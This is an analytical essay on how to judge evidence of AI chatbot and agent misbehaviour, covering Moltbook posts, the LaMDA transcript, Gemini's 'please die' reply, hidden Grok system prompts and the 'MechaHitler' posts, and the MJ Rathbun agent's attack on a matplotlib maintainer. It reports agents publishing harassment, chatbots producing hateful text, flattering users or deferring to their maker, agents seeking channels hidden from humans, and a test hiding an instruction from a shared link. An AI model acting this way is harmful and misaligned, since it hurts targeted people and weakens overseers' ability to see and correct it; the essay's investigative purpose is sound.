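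Readers could not have used plausibility to tell which screenshots of Google's AI answers were real, since the answer recommending glue on pizza was real and looks like an obvious joke. Google could check its own records, but it had a motive to disown the most dangerous answers, and its blog post denying them included no logs. The denial is still some evidence that those screenshots were fake, because the same post admitted to other embarrassing answers.

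Google suggested that anyone who saw a suspicious screenshot should run the search themselves. If the same answer comes up, that is good evidence that the screenshot is real. If it doesn't, the result may mean very little, because Google had already made more than a dozen changes to stop such answers. Once Google has blocked an answer, the search won't reproduce it even if the screenshot is real, so a failed search tells you almost nothing about whether the screenshot is fake. When Roytburg's colleagues at Fortune searched for pizza, cheese and glue in June, no overview appeared, and on that evidence alone they might have called the glue answer a hoax.

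The Verge, however, had recently got the glue answer again, and this time the overview cited a Business Insider article about the original fiasco. So a search that reproduces the reported answer can mislead too, if it is run after the publicity. In principle, if enough websites discussed a fake answer, the overview could start giving it.

### Human writing under a bot's name

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a forum where AI agents could post and people could only watch. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for its owner. Many Moltbook agents ran on an open-source framework called OpenClaw. Within days, screenshots showed agents founding a religion, discussing the overthrow of humanity and asking for private channels that people couldn't read. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, was evidently amazed and shared some of the screenshots about private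 channels.

Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traced the most viral screenshots about private channels. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) reports that two led to people marketing AI messaging apps and the third showed a post that did not exist. The third was therefore fabricated, like the fake overviews, but the other two are harder to classify. In The Verge's *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*, Stewart said only that humans seemed to have written or at least directed some of the viral posts. Business Today (2026) quoted a firmer conclusion from MIT Technology Review, that a human posing as a bot had written the post Karpathy shared.

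If a marketer typed the post, we learn nothing about any model from it. If the marketer told an agent to write about secret channels, a model wrote it, but only on request. The Daily Dot described one user of X (formerly Twitter) who showed how easy that was by posting screenshots of the instructions behind a bot's plan to "overthrow humanity".

Finding a post on Moltbook didn't show who wrote it. Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz found that he could pose as any agent on the site and rewrite any existing post, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*. More than 1.6 million agents had registered, but Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind them, and Nagli had told his own agent to register a million accounts. Even without these flaws, authorship would have been uncertain, because the site accepted posts through an API. The security researcher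 Jamieson O'Reilly told The Verge that human authorship was "close to impossible to measure", because nobody could know what had generated a text before it arrived.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure how many agents were posting on their own and how many were prompted by humans, using 91,792 posts and 405,707 comments. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent that nobody is prompting should post at fairly even intervals. Li calculated each author's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. The coefficient is 0 for an agent that waits exactly four hours every time, and above 1 for an agent that waits an hour, another hour and then ten hours. Li treated anything below 0.5 as a sign of an agent acting on its own and anything above 1 as a sign of human prompting.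 Of the 7,807 authors with at least three posts, 26.5% fell into the first group, 36.8% fell into the second, and the remaining 36.7% were in between.

Li then looked for the first author to raise each of six viral themes. The three who first raised consciousness, the religion and cryptocurrency posted at irregular times. The author who posted the first anti-human manifesto fell in the middle range, and the other two had posted too little to classify. None was clearly autonomous, but three out of six is too few to support Li's summary that the viral narratives were "overwhelmingly human-driven". The secret language, one of the most alarming themes in the press, was one of the two Li couldn't classify. Also, the first post to use a keyword may not be the one in the famous screenshot.

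Timing is also an indirect measure of human involvement. An autonomous agent could look irregular because it runs on a home computer that keeps losing its connection. For reasons like this, Li looked for other signs, such as whether an agent's owner had a Twitter account with no followers. That was true of 18.3% of the most regular agents and 28.5% of the most irregular, a real but modest difference.

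Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours after the security flaws came to light, and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li took this as independent validation of the method, but it may not be fully independent, because an agent that had posted every four hours, fell silent during the outage and then resumed would score above 1 if the 44-hour gap counts as one of its intervals.

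Most of Moltbook was probably machine-written, although the X user with the screenshots concluded that everything on it was fake. Scott Alexander, a blogger who collected notable posts in *Best Of Moltbook* (2026), suspected that one agent had hallucinated a story about the previous year, then found a Reddit comment in which its human owner had described the same thing months earlier. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* added that Alexander had connected an agent of his own, which wrote posts much like the others, and that the volume of posts suggested that machines wrote them. Still, people had the most reason to fake the posts that spread furthest.

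### An edited transcript

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, published *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, a long interview with a Google chatbot that he believed was sentient. In a note at the start, Lemoine said that he and a collaborator had joined several separate chats into one. He said they had also edited some of their own prompts for readability, but "never LaMDA's responses". TweakTown quoted another passage from the document, in which the two wrote that they had edited with "narrative coherence in mind" and meant the result to be enjoyable to read.

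Editing a prompt changes what the reply is evidence of, even when the reply itself is left alone. Lemoine marked each altered prompt "[edited]", and three of his first four have the mark. In one of them, he tells LaMDA he assumes it would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient, and asks whether that's true. LaMDA agrees enthusiastically. The published question is leading, and a reader can't tell whether the original was more or less so.

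Joining separate chats can also mislead readers, because LaMDA's context in a new session would not normally have included the earlier ones. A reply that seems to follow from an earlier remark may have had nothing to do with it. Readers also can't tell what Lemoine and his collaborator left out. If LaMDA had readily denied being sentient in another chat, its claims of sentience in this one would look much less significant.

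Lemoine disclosed the editing, so the transcript wasn't deceptive. It supports the claim that LaMDA produced these sentences, but it is poor evidence about what led to them. Publishing the raw sessions alongside the readable version would have solved most of this problem.

### Accurate text, false description

A transcript can be entirely accurate even when its caption is wrong. In 2017, researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained chatbots to bargain with each other over books, hats and balls. The bots had no incentive to stick to English and drifted into a shorthand. One might produce "i i can i i i everything else", meaning that it would take three items and the other bot could have the rest.

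Newspapers printed the gibberish correctly but reported that Facebook had shut the bots down, often implying that the researchers were frightened. As Kahn recounts, the researchers had instead changed the settings because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, and the work continued. Examining the transcript could not have exposed the error, which was about what the researchers did and why, so a reporter had to ask them.

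Dhruv Batra, one of those researchers, told Kahn that coverage of the 2017 experiment was no doubt in the training data of the models used on Moltbook. Agents there that wrote about secret languages may have been partly imitating a false story.

### A real reply that people dismissed

In November 2024 a Reddit user posted a conversation in which their brother had asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, for help with homework about older adults. After about 20 prompts, according to Tom's Hardware, Gemini produced a short tirade addressed to "you, human". It called the student a burden on society and a stain on the universe, and ended with "Please die. Please." The Reddit user provided screenshots and a link to the conversation on Google's website.

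Many readers didn't believe the exchange, and some called the whole story fake. Others accepted the text but thought the student had arranged it, perhaps by creating a "Gem", a custom persona for Gemini, or by hiding an instruction, as Al-Sibai reported in *Google's Gemini Chatbot Explodes at User*. The student's last question gave them some reason for suspicion because it contained stray text, including the word "Listen" on its own. One theory was that he had slipped in a spoken instruction that the transcript didn't show. In *Regarding viral post where gemini tells user to "please die"*, a thread on Google's developer forum, someone suggested instead that he had copied the extra words from the web page of an online test.

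The student, Vidhay Reddy, denied provoking the reply. In CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, Google called the reply an example of the "non-sensical responses" that language models sometimes give, and said it had broken the company's policies. In a second statement, quoted in Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'*, Google described "an isolated incident specific to this conversation".

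These statements are strong evidence that the exchange happened. Google could check its records, and six months earlier it had quickly disowned fake AI Overviews. If the Gemini conversation had been forged, the company would have had a strong reason to say so. But the statements are poor evidence about the cause. Google didn't blame Reddy, or answer when CBS News asked whether a user could manipulate Gemini into such a reply.

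Anyone who opened the link could continue the conversation from their own account. According to PPC Land, a trade news site working from posts on X, one person replied "But I don't want to" and Gemini answered that it would be best for everyone if they did. That makes a doctored image very unlikely. It is weak evidence about why Gemini wrote the first tirade, because that tirade was already in the context when Gemini answered, whether or not Reddy had planted it. Google then disabled further sharing and continuation of the chat, which ended such tests.

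In *Why is Gemini telling the user to die*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader theorized from the shared link that RLHF had failed to suppress an anti-human persona that the model had picked up from science fiction. Another suggested that Gemini was giving an example of verbal abuse, since some of the homework questions were about abuse. Both explanations fit the transcript, but neither reader could test them.

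### Whether a shared link can be faked

The link persuaded many people because a screenshot is so easy to forge. In *Scheming in the wild*, a study of incidents posted online, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) rely on the same distinction between links and screenshots, writing that shared links "cannot be doctored or faked". They are right that a user can't simply type new words into the chatbot's reply, because the AI company hosts the page. But the page may not include everything that produced the reply.

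Giuseppe Liguori, the chief technology officer of the marketing software company SEOZoom, tested whether a user could hide an instruction from a shared Gemini conversation. By his account in SEOZoom's *Gemini AI*, he told the chatbot to give a false answer in an aggressive tone, then used a bug to remove that instruction before sharing the conversation. The link was genuine, but anyone who opened it would have seen the chatbot turn hostile for no apparent reason. This is one company's blog post, and it doesn't give enough detail for a reader to repeat the test. If it's accurate, it shows that Reddy could have hidden an instruction. Liguori argued that he probably had, because a model was unlikely to produce something so specific and hostile unprompted, but Bing's behaviour the year before is a good reason to doubt that argument.

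A shared ChatGPT conversation can be misleading even without a bug. Users can write custom instructions in their settings that apply to all their chats, and OpenAI states in *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* that people who open a shared link won't see them. Someone could instruct ChatGPT to answer any question about gardening as a murderous robot, ask an innocent question about tomatoes, and share a link that shows the real conversation but not the instruction.

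Memory can have the same effect without any intent to deceive. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved notes, files and connected email, and it may list the sources it used below a reply. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, shared links omit this list, and even the user's own list may not include everything that shaped the reply. So a user might honestly report that nothing prompted a reply when an earlier conversation had shaped it.

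A link may also cover less than the whole conversation. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a user can share a single reply. A link from a personal account is a snapshot that its creator can later update or delete, so an investigator should save a dated copy.

### What each kind of record can establish

| Record | What it supports | What may still be wrong |
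|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Someone has an image of these words | The words may be invented, or the crop may remove the cause |
| Screen recording | The words appeared on a screen, in this order | The user may have altered the page or given instructions before filming |
| Shared link | The company's system stored this text as a chat | Custom instructions, memory and parts of the chat may be missing |
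| Exported log | The user's account contained this history | The user can edit the file after downloading it, and it may omit the operator's instructions |
| Server log | The system received this input and returned this output | Outsiders usually get only the company's description of it |

A screen recording is much better evidence than a screenshot if the user reloads the page on camera, because reloading normally discards any text they changed in the browser. It is better still if they also scroll through the whole conversation and open their settings. A forger could get around this, for instance with a browser extension that changes the text again after each reload, but most people who fake a screenshot for a joke won't bother.

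An exported log provides some of the information missing from a shared link. A ChatGPT data export includes the user's custom instructions. It also lists the identifiers of the link and the original chat for each shared conversation, which an investigator can use to match the export to a link that is still live. If the text in the two matches, any tampering must be elsewhere in the file. Watching the user request and open the export would remove most of the remaining doubt.

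Neither record normally shows the operator's system prompt. A complete log from the right server could include it, along with retrieved pages, memory and the model checkpoint used. But Moltbook's log could show only that some text arrived under an agent's name. To learn whether a model wrote it, an investigator would need records from whoever was running that model.

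## What instructions was the chatbot following that readers could not see?

Even a complete and genuine conversation can leave out the instruction that explains the chatbot's answer. In February 2025, people on X asked Grok, the chatbot built into the site, who spread the most misinformation there. Its answers avoided naming Elon Musk, who owns both X and xAI, the company that makes Grok. When users asked Grok to show its reasoning, they found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". A reader who saw only the question and the answer might have concluded instead that xAI had trained its model to protect Musk.

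Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed a colleague who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", as Fortune (2025) reported. He said that Musk had no part in it and that xAI reverted the change as soon as users pointed it out.

xAI could do this quickly because the instruction was in the system prompt and not in the model. Training has already fixed the weights, the billions of numbers that the model uses to calculate each next token. But the same weights give different probabilities when the context is different, so an operator can change a chatbot's answers to everyone by editing one sentence.

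### White genocide and baseball

In May 2025, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes a user who asked whether a report of a pitcher's pay was accurate. The reply discussed attacks on white farmers and did not mention baseball.

This pattern pointed to the system prompt even before xAI commented. If the model had picked up a false belief in training, it would probably have shown up mostly when people asked about South Africa. A topic is much more likely to appear suddenly in unrelated conversations, and be gone the next day, if someone has added an instruction that applies to every conversation. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that it isn't easy to make a language model spread one person's ideology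 quickly, but that changing the system prompt would be a way to force it.

On 15 May xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to stop employees from changing them without review. It did not publish the wording of the modification. Grok's replies described an instruction to accept the narrative as real, but a chatbot can make up instructions when asked for them.

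The baseball reply doesn't fit that wording well. It called the claim "highly debated" and added that South African courts had described the narrative as "imagined". If the instruction really was to accept the narrative, the model followed it in raising the topic but didn't fully endorse the claim. This is only one reply and the wording is doubtful, but it illustrates why the text of a hidden instruction isn't enough to predict how a model will respond.

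### The "MechaHitler" posts

Musk announced on 4 July 2025 that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over the holiday weekend, the company added lines to Grok's published system prompt, including instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as those claims were well substantiated.

On 8 July Grok posted a series of antisemitic replies. Many followed a post in which a troll account named Cindy Steinberg called children killed by a flood at a Texas summer camp "future fascists". Grok commented on the surname with a catchphrase from an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which historical figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, it named Hitler. It also adopted the name "MechaHitler", which comes from a 1992 video game. It repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times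 in one hour, according to the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025).

People looking for the cause turned to the prompt they could read. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that the behaviour appeared to stem from the weekend's changes, including the "politically incorrect" line, which xAI removed on the day of the posts. Musk gave a different explanation the next day, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate.

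xAI published its own account late on 11 July, and it blamed neither the new line nor the users. As Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported, the company said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought back a set of deprecated instructions, meaning old ones that it had meant to stop using. They stayed live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot. To find the lines responsible, the company ran ablations, tests in which one removes a part and checks whether the behaviour goes away. It named three:

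- a line telling Grok to be blunt, even if politically correct people took offence
- a line telling it to work out the "tone, context and language" of a post and match them in its reply
- a line asking it to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging

xAI said these lines had led Grok to set aside its "core values" in order to be engaging, and to reinforce whatever leanings a user had already expressed, including hate speech earlier in the same thread.

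The times in this account fit what outsiders could see. Sixteen hours after 11 p.m. Pacific is 6 p.m. Eastern the next day, and Czopek reports that at around that time the Grok account called its earlier posts "an unacceptable error". But the same post blamed "an earlier model iteration", which is hard to reconcile with what the company said later.

If xAI is right about the deprecated lines, most people who read the published prompt were probably reading the wrong text. The company had started publishing its prompts after the episode in May so that outsiders could check them, but an update elsewhere in the software had added other instructions. The "politically incorrect" line may still have contributed. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* pointed out that the revised prompt kept this line with a demand for empirical evidence, so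 xAI evidently didn't think the line was dangerous by itself.

Anyone with an archive of Grok's posts could partly check whether the instructions caused the antisemitic replies, because instructions that went live on the night of 7 July can't explain a reply from the 6th. The congressional letter dates the threads only to the days after 4 July, which is too vague to show whether any of them came before the instructions.

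### Did the model matter?

The most far-reaching claim in xAI's statement, which Wccftech quoted at greater length, was that the root cause was "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok". This could mean that the change that set off the posts happened outside the model. The company's account supports that reading, and the posts started and stopped suddenly, as one would expect from such a change. The claim could also mean that the model's own tendencies had nothing to do with the result, but that doesn't follow from the change having happened outside the model.

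Suppose Grok's model praises Hitler in 200 of every 10,000 replies with the three lines in place and never without them, while a rival model given the same lines and threads does so in one of every 10,000. If these invented figures were true, xAI's ablations would correctly identify the lines as the cause, and deleting them would fix the problem. But the choice of model would still make a 200-fold difference, which an ablation on one model can't reveal because the model is the same in every run.

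The three lines are also fairly mild. A company might well ask a customer-service chatbot to match the tone of a message and reply like a human. None of the lines mentions Jews, Hitler or race, so that content must have come from the threads Grok was replying to, from what the model had learned in training, or both. The threads explain a lot, because a troll was in many of them. But Engadget noted that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting.

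Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to lead a research team at Twitter, said in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that he thought a change in training was a more likely cause than a system prompt. He was judging the "politically incorrect" line and had not seen the three lines that xAI later named in its explanation, so his guess about what had changed may be wrong. But he also argued that a developer who wants a model not to produce hateful text should prevent it in post-training or with a filter. If only a system prompt held back the Nazi rhetoric, he said, it was like attaching a plane's wings with duct tape. His argument still applies if xAI's explanation is right, because a model that praises Hitler when told to match the tone of a thread has not learned to refuse firmly enough. Musk made much the same complaint when he said Grok was "too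 compliant".

The direct test would be to give several companies' models the three lines and the same threads, then count the results. This would take little effort, since xAI printed the lines and many of the threads survive in screenshots. If anyone has done it with proper counts, the results are not well known. xAI says it experimented, which is more than Microsoft said about Bing Chat's leaked prompt, but its statement gave no rates with and without each line and mentioned no other model.

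Other evidence about how Grok compares with its rivals is only loosely relevant. The Week's *Grok brings to light wider AI antisemitism* cites CNN's reporting that other chatbots have shown similar behaviour. In one study, a bot often attacked Jewish people even when the initial prompt had not mentioned them. Grok's model is therefore not the only one that can produce such text, but that study used different prompts and did not test how other models would respond to xAI's instructions. PsyPost described research that found Grok's judgments much like those of other leading models, despite its "anti-woke" branding. This is mildly favourable to xAI, because if the models are similar, the instructions are more likely to be what was different on 8 July. However, two models can make similar political judgments and still differ in how readily they copy a bigot's tone.

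Grok does copy users' tone. *@GrokSet* (2026), a dataset of exchanges on X, includes one in which a user swore at Grok while asking why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water. Grok explained, in equally foul language, what heat does to muscle proteins. The reply matches the second of xAI's three lines, but one example can't show whether the instruction or a habit learned in training produced it.

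### How far a system prompt can move a model

Researchers can hold a model fixed, change only the system prompt and count how often a behaviour occurs, but nobody outside xAI could do this for the version of Grok that ran on 8 July. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on a similar behaviour. Fine-tuning had left its models prone to identify themselves as Hitler, and they did so in 31% of cases with no system prompt. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" the rate rose to 69%. With "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" it fell to zero, though one might have expected that prompt to raise it.

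A reader who saw only the replies under the first of those prompts would think the models far worse than they were by default, while one who saw only the replies under the second would think they were fine. Neither prompt mentions Hitler, so reading the prompts would not have helped much in predicting the results. But the tendency came from the fine-tuning, so the replies still depended partly on the model, even though a joke instruction had doubled their number.

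The same experiment shows that a system prompt can matter much less for a related behaviour. On a separate set of questions that the researchers use to detect harmful or hostile attitudes, the models gave misaligned answers 11% of the time with no system prompt and 3% to 19% of the time depending on the prompt, with no clear pattern.

How large is the effect of a prompt compared with the ordinary randomness of a model's replies? *p1* (2026) measured both. Its authors had a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, generate 16 system prompts and then scored the model's answers under each. Scores vary partly because the same prompt yields different answers on different draws, and partly because some prompts are better than others on average. The second part can be found by subtraction:

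variance between prompts = total variance − variance between answers to the same prompt

*p1* found that the variance between prompts was substantially larger than the variance between answers on IFBench, which tests whether a model can follow exact instructions, but smaller on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. A hidden instruction is therefore a serious rival explanation for some kinds of output but a weak one for others. Tone and persona are probably closer to instruction-following than to mathematics, though *p1* did not test them.

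Hidden text can affect a chatbot's behaviour even if it isn't an instruction. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) reviews experiments in which irrelevant sentences, or formatting changes that left the task the same, considerably altered models' performance. An investigator who finds nothing sinister in a system prompt therefore can't rule it out as a cause of the misbehaviour.

### A surname from a web search

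xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July 2025, the day after the posts. Within a week users found that if they asked it for its surname, it might answer with "MechaHitler" material. Someone who knew about the previous week could easily have inferred that the new model had inherited the old one's character, or that xAI had fixed nothing.

The explanation was again in the model's context, but this time no one had written an instruction. According to xAI's account, quoted by Willison (2025), Grok 4 has no surname, so when someone asked for it, the model searched the web and found the viral meme about Grok. Publicity about one episode had become source text for the next, much as reports about Sydney had ended up in Bing Chat's search results. The second episode would probably not have happened without news of the first, so the two should not be treated as independent evidence of a persistent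 trait.

xAI reported another problem of this type. When a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, and then searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject so that it could agree with them. Here the search results are only half of the explanation. The model also had to decide that its maker's views were the right place to look, and that decision was its own contribution.

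The company dealt with both problems by editing the prompt. It told Grok 4 not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching in such cases. It also told the model to base its answers on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or "past Grok". The Decoder noted that xAI also intended to correct the habit of consulting Musk's posts in the model itself, which suggests that the company didn't see it as only a prompt problem.

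### The agent that attacked a volunteer

One company knew both the instructions and the model behind Grok, but perhaps nobody knew both for an agent called MJ Rathbun.

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code contribution from MJ Rathbun, an agent running on OpenClaw, the framework behind many of the agents on Moltbook. He rejected it because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions and had set this task aside for beginners. The agent responded by researching Shambaugh and publishing a 1,100-word attack on him on its blog.

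Shambaugh's series of posts about the incident, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, gives two possible explanations. Either a person had told the agent to do this, directly or through its standing instructions, or the behaviour had developed out of its "soul" document. This file, SOUL.md, describes an OpenClaw agent's personality, and the software adds it to the system prompt at the start of each session. The owner can edit the file and can allow the agent to edit it too. The default version opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It encourages the agent to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking for help, and it ends by inviting the agent to update the file as it learns who it is.

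The operator came forward anonymously about a week after the attack and published the file. In this version, the opening had become "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!", and the advice to have opinions had become advice to have strong ones. The file also contained new instructions not to stand down when the agent was right, not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you", and to champion free speech. It contained no instruction to attack anyone, and the rule in a section headed "The Only Real Rule" was not to be an asshole.

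The operator described the project as a social experiment to find out whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They said they gave it very little guidance, usually in replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They denied telling it to attack Shambaugh or reading the post before it went up. The statement is carelessly written, and on the central fact in dispute, the operator wrote that they "did tell it what to say or how to respond". The surrounding sentences suggest that the word "not" is missing.

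The operator also said that they had switched the agent between several models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it was doing. Outsiders therefore don't know whose model wrote the attack, and the origin of the instructions is uncertain too. In a passage that readers quoted on Hacker News, the operator could not say which "model iteration" had introduced or changed the lines about free speech and not standing down, but assumed that they were added after the agent spent time on Moltbook. If so, one company's model may have written an instruction that another company's model later followed.

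People drew different conclusions from the file. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary it was. Getting a chatbot to misbehave usually takes a jailbreak, an elaborate text designed to get round its safety training, but this file had only some plain English about confidence and free speech. A commenter on Hacker News considered the file malicious because "You're not a chatbot" instructs the agent to pass itself off as a human. But that sentence is in the default file, which every OpenClaw agent starts with unless its owner changes it, so it can't explain what was unusual about this one. Another commenter argued that the agent was calling out what looked like discrimination, which post-training encourages, but had misjudged the situation because the file exaggerated the agent's importance. That is plausible, but testing it would require a comparison with the same model running on the default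 file.

Others doubted that the agent had acted alone. One reader of Shambaugh's blog thought the attack differed too much in tone from the agent's other posts, and suspected that a person was role-playing through the agent. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the piece without the operator's direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent.

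Shambaugh's best evidence was the agent's activity log, which showed that it had worked for 59 hours without a break and had published the attack eight hours in. This is strong evidence against a human doing everything by hand, but much weaker evidence against a human giving one order, since typing "write a post about him" takes a few seconds and leaves the rest of the log unchanged. He later acknowledged this in an interview with the Casualty Actuarial Society, saying that the attack took up only an hour or two of the 59 and that someone could have been steering the agent for part of the time.

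The personality file has a similar weakness. Apart from the last few lines, it matches a copy the agent had posted on its blog, and Shambaugh counted the match in favour of the operator's story. But the operator could also post to that blog, so both copies may have come from the operator. Without a dated history, nobody can confirm that the file was in use on the day of the attack.

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much difference such a file can make. The study ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions per agent. Four agents differed from a control agent only in SOUL.md. Another four kept the default file and ran on different models.

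| What varied | Average words per post or comment | Phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Control (default file, Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 92 | 11 |
| Four personality files, same model | 9 to 261 | 3 to 33 |
| Four other models, default file | 96 to 216 | 14 to 20 |

Behaviour varied more between personality files than between models. The agent that disagreed most was one the researchers had set up as a contrarian, and it disagreed about three times as often as the control. This supports the idea that a few lines in a personality file can make an agent combative.

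The comparison doesn't show that files matter more than models in general. The researchers chose personalities that were as different as possible, and they had told the agent that averaged nine words to speak rarely, so a wide range of results was bound to appear. With one agent per condition, some of the differences may be chance. The scheduled message that woke the agents also varied, telling the control and personality agents to engage "per your SOUL.md personality" but the agents in the model comparison only to engage with the platform. The control is therefore not a clean baseline for the other models.

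The experiment also didn't test a combative file on different models, which Wilson and colleagues list among their next steps. That test would show whether a file like MJ Rathbun's makes every model aggressive or only some. Similarly, giving xAI's three lines to other models would test the claim that Grok's model was irrelevant.

The same paper shows how a tentative explanation of one episode can come to be treated as established. It cites Shambaugh for "documented cases of personality drift and emergent hostile behavior" in agents that edit their own files, and for that reason its own agents were not allowed to edit theirs. Three months earlier, Shambaugh had offered self-editing as one possible explanation and had said he didn't know with confidence whether it had happened.

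### Gemini's rewritten picture requests

Sometimes the hidden text replaces what the user typed. In February 2024 people asked Google's Gemini for pictures of German soldiers from 1943, and it produced Black and Asian men and women in Nazi-era uniforms. It did something similar with America's founding fathers. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Many critics concluded that the company had trained a model with a false view of history.

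Gemini wrote a request and passed it to a separate image model, which drew the pictures. Some users got Gemini to display this request, and it contained words about ethnicity and gender that they had not typed. Google's public explanation was less specific. The company said that tuning meant to make Gemini show a range of people had failed to allow for cases where a range was plainly wrong.

If the displayed requests were accurate, the image model drew what it was asked to, and would have drawn the same soldiers for anyone who typed those words. The pictures would then be evidence about the rewriting step, and about the people at Google who designed it or failed to test it on historical subjects. Readers would learn almost nothing from them about how the image model draws a German soldier when the request doesn't mention ethnicity. Google could test that by sending the users' original requests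 straight to the image model.

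## Which version of the model gave the answer?

Even if a company published the full context behind a reply, readers wouldn't know which model had processed it. A product name such as ChatGPT covers a long series of checkpoints, and often several models at once. The company may also run the same model in slightly different ways on different servers, or run it incorrectly on some of them. Any of these differences can look like a trait of the model family or an effect of training.

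### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

People can easily misread a change between two versions of a model, as an old argument about GPT-4 shows. OpenAI offered developers dated snapshots from March and June 2023, so outsiders could put the same questions to both. For *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked each snapshot whether 500 numbers were prime. GPT-4 did much worse in June, and some journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. Zou was more careful, saying in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that this was "very difficult to say, in general".

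Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noticed that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have got full marks. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, they tried 500 composite numbers (numbers that aren't prime) and found that the March version called almost everything prime, while the June version called almost everything composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that the default guess had flipped and that none of the four versions could do the task. The original study's programming test had a similar flaw, because it failed any answer with extra text around the code and never checked whether the code was correct.

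Chen and his co-authors then added 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. This is weaker evidence of a lost ability than it looks, because many of the new questions were easy. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with a factor below 30, but Chen's team drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, and about two thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. A model that called those numbers composite and all others prime would have scored about 84%, the same as the March version. The match could be a coincidence, but the score doesn't prove that the March version could test for primes.

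GPT-4's behaviour did change. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the June version stopped providing it, so its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. On a second arithmetic task, 67.6% of its final answers differed between March and June. Chance can't explain a difference that large. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that the same study also measured how often a single version changed its answer when asked again, and the rates were only 2.8% and 7.0%.

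Someone who asked GPT-4 in June whether 17,077 was prime would have got a flat, wrong "No". That was only one checkpoint's default guess, so it wasn't enough to conclude that GPT-4 couldn't do arithmetic, or that OpenAI had damaged it to save money, a popular theory at the time.

### Updates under an unchanged name

The dated snapshots made that comparison possible, but most people use a chatbot under a name that stays the same through every update. The name GPT-4o, for example, didn't change in April 2025, when an update caused GPT-4o to flatter its users. Outsiders may or may not notice a change in the chatbot's manner after an update.

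Kirgis and colleagues, who compared ChatGPT's API with its chat interface, also compared results from the same API name on different dates. They tested GPT-5 in early October 2025 with the same 14 opening prompts that an existing benchmark had used in mid-August. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour (such as reinforcing a delusion) as helpful behaviour (such as pushing back). By October the ratio had reversed. GPT-4o's results hardly changed between the same two dates, so differences in how the two groups ran or graded the conversations probably didn't cause the reversal.

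OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) may explain the reversal. On 3 October the company replaced the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model with one meant to respond better to people in distress, and it reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. The dates fit, but the company used a different measure, and the improvement it reported sounds smaller than the reversal. In any case, someone who posted a delusional conversation in August and someone who tried to repeat it in October could have reached opposite conclusions about "GPT-5", both from genuine evidence.

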